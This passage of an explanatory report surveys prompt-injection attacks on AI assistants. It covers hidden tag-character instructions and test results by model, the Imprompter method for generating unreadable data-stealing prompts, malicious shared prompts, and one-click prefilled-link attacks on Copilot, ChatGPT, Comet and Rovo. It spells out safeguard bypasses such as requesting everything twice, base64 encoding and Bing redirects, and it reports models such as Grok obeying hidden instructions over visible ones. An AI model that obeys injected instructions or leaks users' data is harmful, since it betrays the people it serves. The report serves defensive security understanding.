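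The teacher's method uses the same mechanism as a user-delivered attack, although the teacher isn't an attacker. According to Aiersilan and colleagues, the organisers of ICML 2026, a machine-learning conference, also announced that they would put hidden watermarks in material for peer reviewers to catch those who let a chatbot write their reviews.

The team ran four assignments three times on each model up to the end of July 2026, then tested newer models in August. Their results agree with FireTail's for most assistants, but not for Claude.

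| Assistant | FireTail, September 2025 | Aiersilan and colleagues, to July 2026 | Aiersilan and colleagues, newer models |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | Resisted | GPT-5 never obeyed | GPT-5.6 Sol didn't react |
| Copilot | Resisted | Not tested | Not tested |
| Claude | Resisted | Claude 3, 3.5 and 4 obeyed every time | Claude Opus 5 warned the user |
| Gemini | Vulnerable | Gemini 1.5, 2 and 3 Pro models obeyed every time | Gemini 3.1 Pro and 3.6 Flash obeyed every time |
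| Grok | Vulnerable | Grok 4 Fast obeyed every time | Grok 4.5 obeyed every time |
| DeepSeek | Vulnerable | V3 and V3.1 obeyed less than half the time | Not tested |

The disagreement over Claude is hard to resolve. The ratings in the July column rely partly on other people's reports, some from 2024, so they may describe older behaviour. Graves found that Claude Opus 4 could decode tag characters on request when he used it through Anthropic's API, so the characters did reach the model. However, it hardly ever obeyed the hidden instructions without a hint.

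The content of the hidden request may explain part of this. Graves asked for a wrong answer to the user's question, so the model had to fail at its task to comply, while the hidden request in the homework tool was for a small addition to an otherwise normal answer. If models more readily follow hidden requests that fit the visible task, a low score on trivia questions is weak evidence of how they would respond to a hidden instruction to add a link or a sentence.

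The newer models in the last column show three ways of dealing with the characters. GPT-5.6 Sol probably never received them, because OpenAI appears to remove them before the text reaches the model. Gemini and Grok received them and obeyed the hidden instructions. Claude Opus 5 didn't follow the instructions, and opened its reply by saying that the message contained them and summarising them. That warning is more useful than silence to someone who has unknowingly pasted an attack, because they also learn that the source of the text can't be trusted.

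Aiersilan and colleagues also tested hidden instructions that contradicted the visible ones. In the visible text, they told the models not to add any reminders or closing line. Gemini 3.1 Pro added both in all six trials, and Grok 4.5 did so in five. The part of Grok's reasoning shown to users on its website identified the conflict and resolved it in favour of the invisible instructions. The smaller Gemini 3.6 Flash followed the visible request every time.

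Telling the model to disregard any instructions inside the pasted text worked better, stopping the hidden request in nearly every trial. But victims of a user-delivered attack by definition don't suspect anything, so they have no reason to add such a sentence.

All the hidden requests in these experiments were harmless. A model that follows a hidden request to add a reminder about honest work might still refuse to send someone's password to a stranger, and neither FireTail nor Aiersilan and colleagues tested that with pasted text. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI have released newer models since August, and there don't yet seem to be any published results for them.

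### An email campaign that borrowed the characters

Criminals have used tag characters on a very large scale, though for a different purpose. In September 2026, Microsoft reported a phishing campaign it had found while looking for hidden AI instructions in email. Its detector flagged about 21,000 messages on 8 February 2026 and more than 1.3 million the next day. On the busiest day, 26 February, the campaign sent about 2.37 million messages. Heavy traffic continued until mid-May, with a pause almost every weekend.

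The messages offered business loans and came from domains with names like "digitalcapitalboost". Microsoft examined a sample and found no instructions to an AI. The senders had put a single invisible space, U+E0020, in the middle of words such as "funding". People could still read the word, but a spam filter searching for "funding" would miss it. The trick doesn't seem to have worked well against Microsoft, whose other checks, such as the sender's reputation, flagged over 99% of the messages.

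Microsoft's search also suggests that attackers rarely use tag characters against assistants by email. The detector's first version raised false alarms over the flag emoji for England, Scotland and Wales. After Microsoft excluded those, most of the remaining hits outside the loan campaign came from email-security systems, mailbox providers and researchers forwarding or testing such messages. The search covered only email, so it would have missed hidden text that someone copied from a web page into a chatbot.

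## Unreadable prompts offered for others to try: the Imprompter study

An attacker can also leave a payload visible but make it meaningless to a human reader. In *Imprompter*, Fu, Li and colleagues (2024) showed how to generate such prompts automatically and used them to extract personal details from two commercial assistants.

Their paper opens with an imagined user, Alice, who is writing a cover letter. She searches a prompt marketplace, a website where people sell or share prompts, for one that will make an assistant polish her letter. The prompt she finds is a jumble of punctuation, word fragments in several languages and a few English words. She enters it anyway, along with her letter, into LeChat, an assistant from the French company Mistral. The reply is empty, so Alice assumes the prompt doesn't work and looks for another.

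LeChat has picked out the user's name, phone number, email address, postal code and job, and put them in the web address of a picture. As in Samoilenko's attack, the picture is a single transparent pixel, and the user's browser has already sent that web address to the attacker's server.

Alice is fictional, but the prompt is real and did this when the researchers ran it on LeChat. A few of its English words, such as "names" and "conversation", hint at its purpose, though Fu and colleagues argue that readers see the hint only once they know what the prompt does. But the prompt contains the address of the attacker's server, which a wary user could notice without understanding the rest.

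### How the search works

The attacker needs a model similar to the one behind the target product, and it must be open-weight, meaning that anyone can download its parameters. Fu and colleagues used Mistral Nemo as a stand-in for the model in LeChat. With the parameters, a program can calculate how likely the model is to write a certain text after a prompt, and estimate which changes to the prompt would make that text more likely.

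The researchers wanted the model to write a tool call, which is text in a fixed format that makes the surrounding software do something, such as load a picture or open a web page. To find prompts that would do this, they adapted Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), an algorithm that others had developed for finding jailbreaks.

1. The researchers collect example conversations and write down the exact tool call they want for each, including the data it should carry.
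2. They draft a prompt in rough English, adding stray punctuation to make it longer.
3. For each token in the draft, the program uses the model's parameters to list 256 promising replacements. It picks some of these at random and scores the prompts that result.
4. It keeps the ten best prompts, makes the best one the new draft and repeats the process.

The score depends on how likely the model is to write the desired tool call. For a prompt x, a conversation c and a desired tool call y, it is

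L(x) = −log P(y | c, x)

averaged over the example conversations. Lower is better. If the model would write the desired call with a probability of 1%, the score is about 4.6, and at 50% it is about 0.7. The researchers add a second term of the same kind, with an adjustable weight, for the start of the call. This part is the same in every conversation and contains the attacker's address.

They added this term because a tool call has to be almost perfect. People searching for a jailbreak usually aim for a short opening such as "Sure, here is how to", after which the model tends to continue by itself. But in a tool call, a misplaced bracket can stop the picture from loading. The rest of the address also has to be different for each user because it contains that user's data.

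Aiming for the exact call may not always work best. Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr (2026), in *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments*, had more success searching for prompts that made an agent announce in ordinary words what it was about to do. But their attacks asked for fixed actions, such as sending a particular email, so the agent didn't have to pick out a user's details and fit them into an address.

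Because the score doesn't reward unreadability, Fu and colleagues made the prompts unreadable by limiting which tokens the program could use as replacements, for example by excluding all English words. Willison (2024) explains that the method exploits models' knowledge of many languages, since foreign tokens can have the same effect as the English ones they replace.

If a prompt still contained words that revealed its purpose, the researchers replaced them with punctuation and ran the search again. Alice's prompt came from two runs. The first took 44 hours and found a prompt that produced a correct tool call 97% of the time but still contained words like "extracted". Replacing those words reduced the success rate to zero, and another 16 hours of searching raised it to 100%.

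### What the prompts extracted

The researchers first tried to extract keywords from conversations. They ran the search on 100 conversations from ShareGPT, a collection of people's chats with ChatGPT, and tested the resulting prompts three times on each of 100 others. They used three downloaded models, Mistral Nemo, GLM-4 and Llama 3.1, which have between 9 and 70 billion parameters. Depending on the prompt and the model, 79% to 92% of the trials produced a correct tool call. In the correct calls, 77% to 90% of the words sent came from the conversation.

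For the attack on personal details, the researchers took 49 real conversations about job, visa and other applications from the WildChat collection and replaced the blacked-out details with fake ones. They used 24 conversations to search for prompts and 25 for testing. They then ran the best prompts on LeChat and on ChatGLM, a Chinese assistant, once per conversation, along with a plain-English prompt that asked for the same thing.

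| Prompt | Where it ran | Correct tool calls | Share of sent items that were personal details | Share of the user's personal details sent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alice's prompt | Mistral Nemo, downloaded | 100% | 80% | 47% |
| Alice's prompt | LeChat | 100% | 70% | 41% |
| Plain English | LeChat | 44% | 80% | 48% |
| Unreadable prompt A | ChatGLM | 96% | 0% | 0% |
| Unreadable prompt B | ChatGLM | 92% | 35% | 63% |
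| Plain English | ChatGLM | 40% | 89% | 48% |

The last two columns count only the trials in which the tool call was correct. The success rate for LeChat itself is 70%. The paper's summary gives nearly 80% for LeChat, but that matches the result for the downloaded model. Both figures slightly understate the attack's success, because the prompt also asked for the topic of the conversation, which the researchers counted as an error because it isn't a personal detail.

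The test conversations contained 7.4 personal details on average, so Alice's prompt leaked about three per conversation on LeChat. The plain-English prompt was at least as accurate when it worked, but it worked less than half the time. If failed attempts count as leaking nothing, Alice's prompt leaked about twice as much. The search therefore made the prompt more reliable as well as harder to read, at least in this small test.

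An attack can trigger a correct tool call and still fail. Prompt A made ChatGLM contact the attacker's server in 24 of 25 conversations, but each time ChatGLM sent only a piece of the prompt itself. Fu and colleagues suspect that the model behind ChatGLM was larger than the version of GLM-4 they had downloaded, and quite different from it.

The researchers also hid instructions in pictures. This is easier in one respect, because a program can change a pixel's colour very slightly but can only swap one token for another. A person also can't tell by looking at a picture what it will make a model do. The researchers altered six pictures to work on PaliGemma, a small Google model that reads images, and between 82% and 88% of trials produced a correct tool call. The changes were especially hard to see in a photo of doughnuts because of its blurred background and speckled icing. The researchers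 ran all of these tests on their own computers because they found no suitable commercial assistant.

### Mistral's fix

Fu and colleagues told Mistral about the problem on 9 September 2024. Mistral rated it medium severity and, four days later, stopped LeChat from displaying images from outside servers. The researchers confirmed that this blocked the attack. In its public *Changelog*, Mistral noted that users had to willingly paste the prompt and provide personal data, and reported that no user was affected. ChatGLM's developers heard about the problem on 18 September and had only begun working on it when the paper came out in October.

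Willison thought all chat interfaces should restrict pictures this way. Like Microsoft's fix for Bing, though, this restriction blocks only one way to send data out, so an assistant with other ways may still leak it. 0DIN's *Mistral LeChat Data Exfiltration via Email Embedded Indirect Prompt Injection*, an undated security report, describes a separate leak in which commands inside an email made LeChat send conversation data to an attacker's web address.

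### Whether unreadable prompts work on newer models

Fu and colleagues warned that their method might fail against products with no similar open-weight model. Later research mostly supports this warning. *The Resurgence of GCG Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models* (2025) notes that the ability of such prompts to carry over between models "remains weak".

Hofer and colleagues took attacks that had worked on Qwen3-4B, a small open-weight model, and tried them unchanged on seven other models. The models were running as agents that read emails, files and other material for a user. The attacks succeeded 22% to 36% of the time on larger Qwen models, up to 7.7% on Gemini 2.5 Flash, and less than 2% on GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.5. If this pattern holds for pasted prompts, the most exposed companies are those whose products run on models closely related to ones they have released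 openly.

The comparison with Alice's prompt isn't exact, because Hofer and colleagues put gibberish before and after a plain-English instruction that a person could still have read. *SlotGCG* (2026) also provides some contrary evidence, reporting that jailbreaks from an improved version of the algorithm carried over well to several closed models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro. All of these models are now at least a generation old.

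Attackers may have little reason to use gibberish, since readable attacks did better in Hofer and colleagues' experiments. The researchers had GPT-5 write attacks in ordinary language and revise them based on the target's responses. These attacks succeeded 45% of the time against Qwen3-4B, compared with 24% for gibberish attacks, and took less computing time to find.

The readable attacks worked against GPT-5 in only about 5% of trials. But when the researchers designed attacks to work across many tasks, at least one of four attempts succeeded for 30% of the task-attack combinations they tried. Text written as an urgent order from an administrator mostly had no effect on GPT-5. The successful attacks fitted in with what the user had asked for, which would probably also make them look less suspicious to someone about to paste them.

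An attacker who wants unreadable text no longer needs a long search to produce it. SC Media's *New attack bypasses AI guardrails by encrypting malicious prompts* (2026) describes how Grok leaked users' data after decrypting instructions from a web page that also supplied the key.

### Malicious prompts that read normally

The people who plant instructions on real websites mostly use plain language and reuse the same few sentences. *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (2026) sorted about 15,300 such instructions into 363 templates, 54 of which accounted for 95% of the instructions. Simple wording can also be enough to extract data. *Simple Prompt Injection Attacks Can Leak Personal Data Observed by LLM Agents* (Alizadeh, Samei and colleagues, 2025) tested attacks on an agent for a fictitious bank. Most of the models tested leaked personal data but not passwords. They were more likely to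 leak a password when the attack also asked for one or two other details.

The closest recent counterpart to Alice's prompt comes from a security company. Check Point Research's *ChatGPT Data Leakage via a Hidden Outbound Channel* (2026) describes a prompt that, once pasted into ChatGPT, leaked summaries of the user's later messages. It could also send text from uploaded files, or ChatGPT's own conclusions, such as those about the user's symptoms.

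The data left through the environment where ChatGPT runs small programs. OpenAI had blocked this environment from connecting to the internet, but programs in it could still look up domain names such as example.com. Each lookup sends a request for the name's numerical address, which eventually reaches a server run by the name's owner. An attacker who owns a domain can therefore receive data that a program includes in the names it looks up. For Maria, the name might start with "dentist-tuesday-3pm".

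ChatGPT gave no warning and didn't ask for approval. According to Check Point Research, the model treated the environment as unable to send data out, so it didn't classify what it was doing as a transfer. OpenAI had already found the underlying problem itself, and finished rolling out a fix on 20 February 2026.

This attack didn't rely on pictures, so a fix like Mistral's wouldn't have stopped it. Because the prompt appeared to improve ChatGPT's answers, it also gave the user a reason to stay in the same conversation and keep adding to it, whereas the empty reply to Alice's prompt might lead a user to start a new chat.

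### Prompt marketplaces and template libraries

Check Point Research expects attackers to spread such prompts through the many websites, forums and social media posts that recommend "top prompts" for work. Attackers could also sell them on prompt marketplaces. *PRSA* (2024), a study of how to steal prompts, selected 360 prompts on sale at two marketplaces, PromptBase and Prompti AI. Each came with an example input and its output. A malicious seller could show a genuine example but supply a different prompt, or supply one that produces the same output and also leaks data.

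Software developers also share prompts, and these can include settings as well as text. Hackread's *AgentSmith Flaw in LangSmith's Prompt Hub Exposed User API Keys, Data* describes the Prompt Hub, run by the company LangChain, as a public library of reusable prompts, many of which work as agents. In June 2025, The Hacker News (2025) reported a flaw in the hub, discovered by the security company Noma Security. An attacker could publish an agent with a harmless prompt but settings that sent all its traffic through the attacker's server. Anyone who adopted the agent would give away their prompts, uploaded files and API keys.

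LangChain responded within eight days. According to BeyondMachines' *LangChain patches vulnerability called "AgentSmith" that exposed API Keys and user data*, LangChain added a warning when users copy an agent with such settings, and a banner on the agent's page. Much as Mistral had said of its own users, LangChain stressed that the flaw affected only people who "actively chose to interact with malicious public prompts", but people choose these prompts without knowing that they are malicious.

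The library had a related problem in 2026, in the software that programs use to download its prompts. CraftedSignal (2026) describes a downloaded prompt as "executable configuration" because it could contain settings and components that the software would put into effect. OSV's security advisory on the flaw, *PYSEC-2026-2582*, warns that a malicious prompt could let its author intercept messages between an application and its language model. The application's users would have no chance to inspect the prompt, since the developer chose it for them.

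People who adopt a shared prompt often don't change it. *When AI Meets the Web* (2025) examined chatbots that website owners add to their sites and found that most used the supplier's template for their instructions, either exactly or with slight changes. The website owners had chosen their supplier, so ordinary users might treat a stranger's prompt with more care.

### Would anyone paste a prompt they can't read?

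Fu and colleagues didn't test whether people would do what Alice did, or ask anyone to read the prompts. They estimated how unreadable the prompts were using perplexity, a measure of how unexpected a text is to a language model. Ordinary English scores below 10 on the model they used, and Alice's prompt scores 7,489. The text is certainly odd, but perplexity doesn't measure whether a person would guess its purpose, or run it anyway.

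An unreadable prompt hides the malicious instruction from a user who reads it, but this could work against the attacker because the user also can't see any sign that the prompt will polish a cover letter. A prompt with instructions in tag characters doesn't have this problem, because its visible part looks normal.

The attacker therefore needs to explain the gibberish. Fu and colleagues suggest using it to attract people, with a post promising that you won't believe what the prompt does to ChatGPT. Check Point Research suggests presenting the prompt as a trick that unlocks paid features for free, since people expect a hack to look strange. Both ideas are plausible, but neither team tried them on real users.

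The nearest evidence from real attacks involves commands that people run on their own computers, as in the ClickFix campaigns. Tech Newsday's *Hackers abuse ChatGPT sharing feature to spread malware* reports that criminals disguised shared ChatGPT and Grok conversations as software installation guides and persuaded victims to run commands that infected their computers. Security Boulevard's *Threat Actors Abuse ChatGPT Chats to Host Fake Outage Page, Deliver Malware* (2026) describes a similar guide in a shared Claude conversation, presented as Apple Support's instructions for installing Claude Code on a Mac.

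Many of these victims probably couldn't have explained what the command did. But genuine installation commands look cryptic too, and people are used to copying them from guides. Most prompts are in ordinary language, so a user has more reason to be suspicious of an unreadable one.

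## Links that fill in a prompt and run it

A link can deliver an attacker's prompt without the user copying anything. Many assistants accept a prompt as part of their web address, so an attacker can put one in a link and wait for someone to click it. For example, if an address for Microsoft Copilot ends in "?q=Hello", Copilot opens with "Hello" as the user's message. The text after the equals sign can be several paragraphs long.

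The feature exists to save time. Digital Inspiration's *Chat faster with AI Chatbots from Chrome's Address Bar* explains how to set up shortcuts that send a question to a chatbot from the browser's address bar. Website owners use the same feature for buttons such as "Open in ChatGPT". *Concepts*, part of the manual for a plugin that adds these buttons, gives their standard prompt, which tells the assistant to read the current page because the visitor wants to ask about it. Some businesses write self-promoting prompts for these buttons.

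### Links that wait and links that run

Some prefilled links put the prompt in the input box and wait for the user to press Enter, while others run it as soon as the page loads. In *Let users share and auto-submit AI Studio prompts with a simple URL*, a post on a Google developer forum, Ruan_Spies asked Google to support both kinds in AI Studio, with one URL parameter for the prompt and another for submitting it. According to the post, Lovable, a service that builds apps from written descriptions, already supported both.

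Whether a link only fills in the prompt or also runs it, the model receives the same message under a genuine user tag, but the user's part is very different. Suppose Maria gets an email with a link that promises soup recipes from Copilot. If the link only fills in the prompt, she can read the stranger's text before she presses Enter. If the link also runs it, she can only decide whether to click, based on the email and the link's destination. The destination is a real Microsoft page, so following the usual anti-phishing advice to check for a fake address would only reassure her.

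The user may not be able to stop the attack once it starts. In Ars Technica's *A single click mounted a covert, multistage attack against Copilot* (2026), the security researcher Dolev Taler says an attack he found on Copilot worked even if the user closed the tab immediately.

Anthropic's Claude used to have both kinds of link. Oasis Security's *Hijacking Claude Desktop Through the claude:// URL Scheme* describes how a link to the Claude website only filled in the prompt, while a link to the Claude Desktop app also ran it immediately. The prompt then appeared in the conversation, but Claude Desktop shows only the first lines of a long message, so Oasis Security put a harmless request for a picture made of letters at the top and the malicious instructions further down. Anthropic has since changed Claude Desktop so that the user has to send the prompt.

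Waiting for the user to press Enter helps only if the input box shows the whole prompt, and on the Claude website it didn't always. Luz (2026) reported in *Claudy Day* that certain formatting tags in a link were invisible in the box, although Claude read them when the user pressed Enter. An attacker could use them to hide instructions behind an ordinary request, much as Goodside did with tag characters. The hidden instructions made Claude search the user's past conversations and upload what it found to the attacker's Anthropic account, which Claude's restricted environment allowed it to contact. Anthropic fixed the hidden-text flaw before Luz published.

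### Three attacks on Microsoft Copilot

The security company Varonis, where Taler works, published three attacks on Copilot that each start with one click on a genuine Microsoft link. *Reprompt* (2026) and *CoSnitch* (2026) concern Copilot Personal, the consumer version. *SearchLeak* (2026) concerns Microsoft 365 Copilot Enterprise Search, which employees use to search their company's emails and files.

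| | Reprompt | SearchLeak | CoSnitch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product | Copilot Personal | Microsoft 365 Copilot Enterprise Search | Copilot Personal |
| What one click put within reach | Name, location, past chats | Emails, calendar, files in SharePoint and OneDrive | Connected Gmail, Google Drive, calendar and OneDrive, past chats, saved memory |
| How the data left | Copilot opened web addresses | The browser loaded a picture by way of Bing | Copilot opened a web address |
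| Reported to Microsoft | 31 August 2025 | No date given | December 2025 |
| Fixed | 13 January 2026 | By 15 June 2026 | 18 August 2026 |
| Severity score, out of 10 | None given | 6.5 or 7.5 | 8.8 |
| Known real use | None | None | None |

**Reprompt.** Copilot had two safeguards against leaking data through web addresses. It usually required a reason before it opened an address, and it sometimes removed sensitive data first. Researchers at Varonis supplied a reason by presenting the task as a puzzle about a picture of a bird. They got past the second safeguard by asking Copilot to do everything twice and compare the results. In one test, Copilot removed a secret phrase from the first address it opened but left it in the second. Varonis concluded that the safeguard covered only the first request, probably to keep Copilot fast.

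The page Copilot opened then contained instructions for what to send next. In Varonis's example, the attacker's server requests, in turn, the time, the user's location, everything Copilot has learned about the user and a summary of their last conversation. Copilot includes each answer in the next address it opens. An attacker could adapt the questions to the answers, such as by requesting more sensitive details after learning where the victim works.

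This means even someone who read the whole link couldn't have worked out what the attacker was after. Only the first instructions arrived through the user, and Copilot got the rest from web pages, which makes those later instructions indirect injection.

BeyondMachines lists when Varonis reported the flaw and when Microsoft patched it. The flaw did not affect the business version, Microsoft 365 Copilot, but Varonis soon found a way into that too.

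**SearchLeak.** Copilot's search box accepted queries from links, as search engines have for decades, but Copilot treated the query as instructions as well as search terms. An attacker could therefore write a link that made Copilot find an email and put its title into the address of an image.

Copilot Search couldn't reach the internet itself, so the data had to leave through the employee's browser, as in Samoilenko's attack. Microsoft had two safeguards against this, and the researchers found a gap in each.

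1. Microsoft turned any code in Copilot's answer into plain text, so that the browser wouldn't load a picture. But it did this only once the answer was complete, while the browser displayed the answer as Copilot wrote it. By the time Microsoft's software had disarmed the code, the browser had already requested the picture.
2. The page could load pictures only from approved sites. Bing was one of them, and Bing offers a search for pictures similar to one at a given address. To run that search, Bing's own server opens the address. The researchers had the browser ask Bing about a picture on their server, with the email's title in the picture's address, and Bing passed the title on.

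The gradual display of answers, which could have alerted a victim of Samoilenko's attack, here gave the attacker time to get the data out.

The published example takes only the subject line of an email, but subject lines sometimes contain login codes. Varonis argues that an attacker could have reached anything Copilot could find for the employee, such as salary information or plans for an acquisition. This is plausible because Copilot searches with the employee's permissions. However, extracting a long document through web addresses would take more work than extracting a subject line.

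**CoSnitch.** The researchers learned how to run this attack from Copilot itself. They asked why a link couldn't run a prompt automatically and kept asking about its answers. Copilot eventually mentioned an undocumented setting that could be added to a link's address, and explained how Microsoft had disabled it. Chatbots often invent technical details, but this setting existed and still worked. When the researchers built a link with it, the prompt ran.

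Once the prompt was running, Copilot could search any accounts the user had connected to it. In one test it retrieved an email containing a password. Varonis describes how an attacker could have Copilot encode such data, so that filters looking for passwords wouldn't recognise it, and then open a URL containing the result. The complete prompt that Varonis published, however, sends only the email address of whoever last wrote to the user.

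Varonis advises users to read a prefilled prompt before it runs, which is sensible in general but would have been impossible with this link.

Varonis also counts a third flaw as part of CoSnitch, but it works without a prefilled link. When a user asked Copilot to summarise a web page, hidden text on the page made Copilot write the attacker's instructions to its saved memory, which is indirect injection. The instructions stayed there until the user deleted them, even if the user changed their password. In one example, the hidden text made Copilot describe a known security flaw as no risk. Varonis believes a prompt in a link could also have written to the memory, but demonstrated only the attack through a summary.

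### Severity and evidence of real use

The severity scores come from the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), a standard formula that security teams use to decide what to fix first. Microsoft gave SearchLeak (CVE-2026-42824 in the public catalogue of software flaws) a score of 6.5, and the US National Vulnerability Database gave it 7.5, according to The Hacker News' *One-Click Microsoft 365 Copilot Flaw Could Have Let Attackers Steal Emails* (2026).

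The scores may differ because the two organisations disagreed about whether clicking a link counts as an action by the victim. Under the formula, a flaw that anyone can easily exploit over the internet to read data, but not to change it, scores 6.5 if the victim has to act and 7.5 if not.

Microsoft did count the click when it scored CoSnitch (CVE-2026-24301), which lowered the score from 9.8 to 8.8. CoSnitch still scored higher than SearchLeak because Microsoft assumed that an attacker could also alter data and disrupt the service, even though it titled the entry an "Information Disclosure Vulnerability". The scores therefore don't show which attack exposed more. United Nations University notes that CoSnitch affected only the consumer product, and a company's mail and files may well be worth more to a criminal than one person's Gmail. Microsoft rated both flaws "critical" on its own scale.

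Nobody has reported a real attack that used any of the three. Two days after the patch for Reprompt, Malwarebytes' *“Reprompt” attack lets attackers steal data from Microsoft Copilot* (2026) found no evidence that it had been used in a real attack. ThaiCERT's *Microsoft 365 Copilot Vulnerability Could Allow Data Theft Through a Link Click* reports the same for SearchLeak, and Microsoft marked CoSnitch as not exploited.

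This is partly reassuring, because Microsoft can see what happens on its own servers, and a link with a long prompt in it should be fairly easy to search for. But Varonis argues that the requests Copilot made during CoSnitch looked just like those it makes when summarising a page for a user. CoSnitch also went unfixed for about eight months after Varonis reported it, and Microsoft credits three people with finding it, only one of them from Varonis. If they found it independently, an attacker could have too.

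### Whether the basic link ran the prompt

Varonis published two conflicting accounts of what the basic link did in Copilot Personal. *Reprompt*, published in January 2026, says that a link ending in "?q=Hello" made Copilot process the word exactly as if the user had typed it and pressed Enter. *CoSnitch*, published in August, says that this kind of link "only pre-fills the input" and that the prompt wouldn't run by itself without the undocumented setting.

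The basic link probably did run prompts when Varonis tested it in 2025. Varonis called Reprompt a one-click attack, and Taler told Ars Technica that the malicious task started immediately. If the August description had applied, the victim would also have had to press Enter after seeing the odd puzzle about the bird.

Varonis doesn't explain the discrepancy, so any explanation is a guess. Microsoft may have changed the link in the autumn of 2025, after hearing about Reprompt, and finished the rest of the patch in January. That would explain why CoSnitch, which Varonis reported before the patch, needed an extra setting, since the setting would have been unnecessary if the basic link still ran prompts. It would also fit with Copilot's remark that Microsoft had disabled automatic running. The August description may also reflect how the link behaved at the time of publication, not when Varonis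 reported the flaw.

### ChatGPT, Comet and Rovo

Other assistants had the same weakness, and ChatGPT's became known before Copilot's. Tenable's *OpenAI ChatGPT Prompt Injection via ?q= Parameter in Web Interface* (2025) describes how ChatGPT submitted prompts contained in links without asking the user. A link could contain a prompt to save an instruction in ChatGPT's memory or to summarise a malicious web page. In the second case, the link looked harmless because the real instructions were on the page.

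Tenable, a security company, reported this to OpenAI on 15 April 2025. OpenAI announced on 30 April that all users had the fix, but a week later Tenable found the problem was still there. On 8 May OpenAI asked Tenable for ideas. In July OpenAI said it had added a protection that relies on a label browsers attach to each request to show whether it came from another website.

Such a label can help ChatGPT distinguish a question typed into the address bar from a link on a stranger's page, so it can keep the convenience while blocking many attacks. The label is less useful for a link in a separate email program, because no website sent the user there and the browser may label the request as if the user had typed the address.

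Tenable's *HackedGPT*, published in November 2025, still described ChatGPT as automatically submitting prompts contained in links. Tenable confirmed that several weaknesses in the article remained in GPT-5, but didn't say whether this was one of them.

The article also describes a trick that relied on Bing, seven months before SearchLeak did. OpenAI's check on web addresses always approved Bing addresses, and Bing gives each search result a Bing address that forwards visitors to the real page. Tenable got a page for each letter of the alphabet into Bing's results. ChatGPT could then spell out private data by displaying the matching Bing links in order, much as Schwartzman's list of addresses had allowed. Both companies trusted Bing addresses and overlooked that Bing could forward requests to any site.

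The security company LayerX found a similar flaw in Comet, Perplexity's web browser with a built-in AI assistant. One link could make Comet consult its memory and connected accounts instead of searching the web. In tests, LayerX used such links to copy a user's emails and calendar invitations to its own server. Perplexity's safeguards blocked attempts to send sensitive data unencoded, but did not block the same data in base64, a common encoding that anyone can reverse. CoSnitch later used base64 too.

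LayerX reported the flaw on 27 August 2025, four days before Varonis reported Reprompt. Perplexity replied that it saw no security impact and marked the report "Not Applicable". That assessment is hard to reconcile with a test in which a stranger's link copied someone's mailbox.

Varonis' *RovoBlast* (August 2026) described the same kind of attack on Rovo, Atlassian's assistant for businesses. Rovo can search Atlassian's products, which many companies use to plan projects and store internal documents, and connected services such as Slack, Google Workspace and Microsoft 365. Rovo ran the prompt in a link without warning the user or asking for confirmation.

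Varonis needed fewer tricks with Atlassian's Rovo than with Copilot. Rovo usually retrieved and summarised sensitive information at the first request, so Varonis didn't have to ask for everything twice. An attacker also didn't need to know which company the victim worked for. If the link left out the company's identifier, Atlassian filled in the right one, so a single link could work on employees at many companies.

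Accounts differ on how the data left Rovo. Varonis emphasises a built-in research agent that can browse websites in several steps without further input from the user. The Hacker News (2026), drawing on the public record of Varonis's report, describes a simpler method in which Rovo put the data into the address of an image and fetched the image. In the demonstration, this leaked a private API key from an internal document. Atlassian fixed the flaw on its own servers on 8 July 2026 and paid a $6,000 reward. The flaw has no CVE number, and there are no reports of its use in real attacks.

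Around the same time, the security company PromptArmor found another way to get data out of Rovo, using instructions hidden in a file that the user uploads. According to The Hacker News, PromptArmor considered this flaw still open on 5 August, and it's unclear whether the July fix affected it. The user hands over the file, as in the tests by Lian and colleagues, but the attack doesn't start until the user makes a request, whereas the link included the attacker's own request.

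### Which assistants still run linked prompts

As of December 2026, Lovable is the only service specifically reported to run linked prompts as an intended feature, and that report is second-hand. The companies behind most of the assistants in the attacks above have either made linked prompts wait for the user or fixed the attack another way. For several assistants, though, the evidence is limited.

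| Assistant | What a linked prompt does | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Claude, website and desktop | Waits | Oasis Security |
| Copilot Personal | Waits | Varonis on the basic link, and Microsoft's August patch |
| ChatGPT | Probably waits | Remarks by users |
| Microsoft 365 Copilot Search | Unclear | Microsoft fixed SearchLeak, but any of several changes would have stopped it |
| Rovo | Unclear | Atlassian fixed RovoBlast, but the published accounts don't describe the change |
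| Perplexity and Comet | Unclear | Comet ran linked prompts in LayerX's tests, and Perplexity rejected the report |
| Grok | Unclear | One user's complaint that it answers at once |
| Gemini | Nothing, because it ignores prompts in links | Two plugin makers |
| Lovable | Can run at once | A request on Google's forum |

The evidence on ChatGPT comes from people who want it to submit prompts automatically. *ChatGPT Auto Submit Query* (eeriemyxi, 2026) offers a small script that does this, and explains that ChatGPT fills in the prompt but deliberately doesn't submit it, for security reasons. *No ?q= Endpoint, No Excuse, This is why ChatGPT Is Falling Behind*, an undated complaint on OpenAI's forum, calls the extra step "an arrogant product decision" and denies that it has anything to do with security. It says the extra click is a real burden at 50 questions a day, and that Google, Grok, Kimi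 and DeepSeek would have answered in the meantime.

The complaint does not reliably describe what those competitors do. According to *Concepts*, DeepSeek had no documented way to accept a prompt in a link in late 2025 and early 2026. But the complaint does show why a company might be tempted to remove the pause again. Someone who types a question into the address bar has already decided to ask it, so a second confirmation only slows them down. Removing the pause is dangerous when the prompt comes from a stranger's link.

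Gemini avoids the problem by not accepting prompts from links, but website owners have found a workaround. *Share to AI*, a plugin that adds assistant buttons to websites, copies the prompt to the visitor's clipboard and opens Gemini. The visitor then has to paste the prompt, and can read it before pressing Enter. But as in Samoilenko's attack, the website has chosen what is on the clipboard, and this time the visitor expects it to be a prompt.

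## "Summarize with AI" buttons that also write to the assistant's memory

On some business websites, the "Summarize with AI" button is a link that opens the visitor's assistant with a prefilled prompt. The prompt asks the assistant to summarise the page and to remember the company as a trusted source. In February 2026 Microsoft reported finding dozens of these prompts. It named the practice AI Recommendation Poisoning and classes it as both prompt injection and memory poisoning.

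### How a saved note affects later answers

When OpenAI first gave ChatGPT a memory, the model could write short notes about the user, and ChatGPT put those notes into the model's input in every later conversation (Willison, 2024, *Memory and new controls for ChatGPT*).

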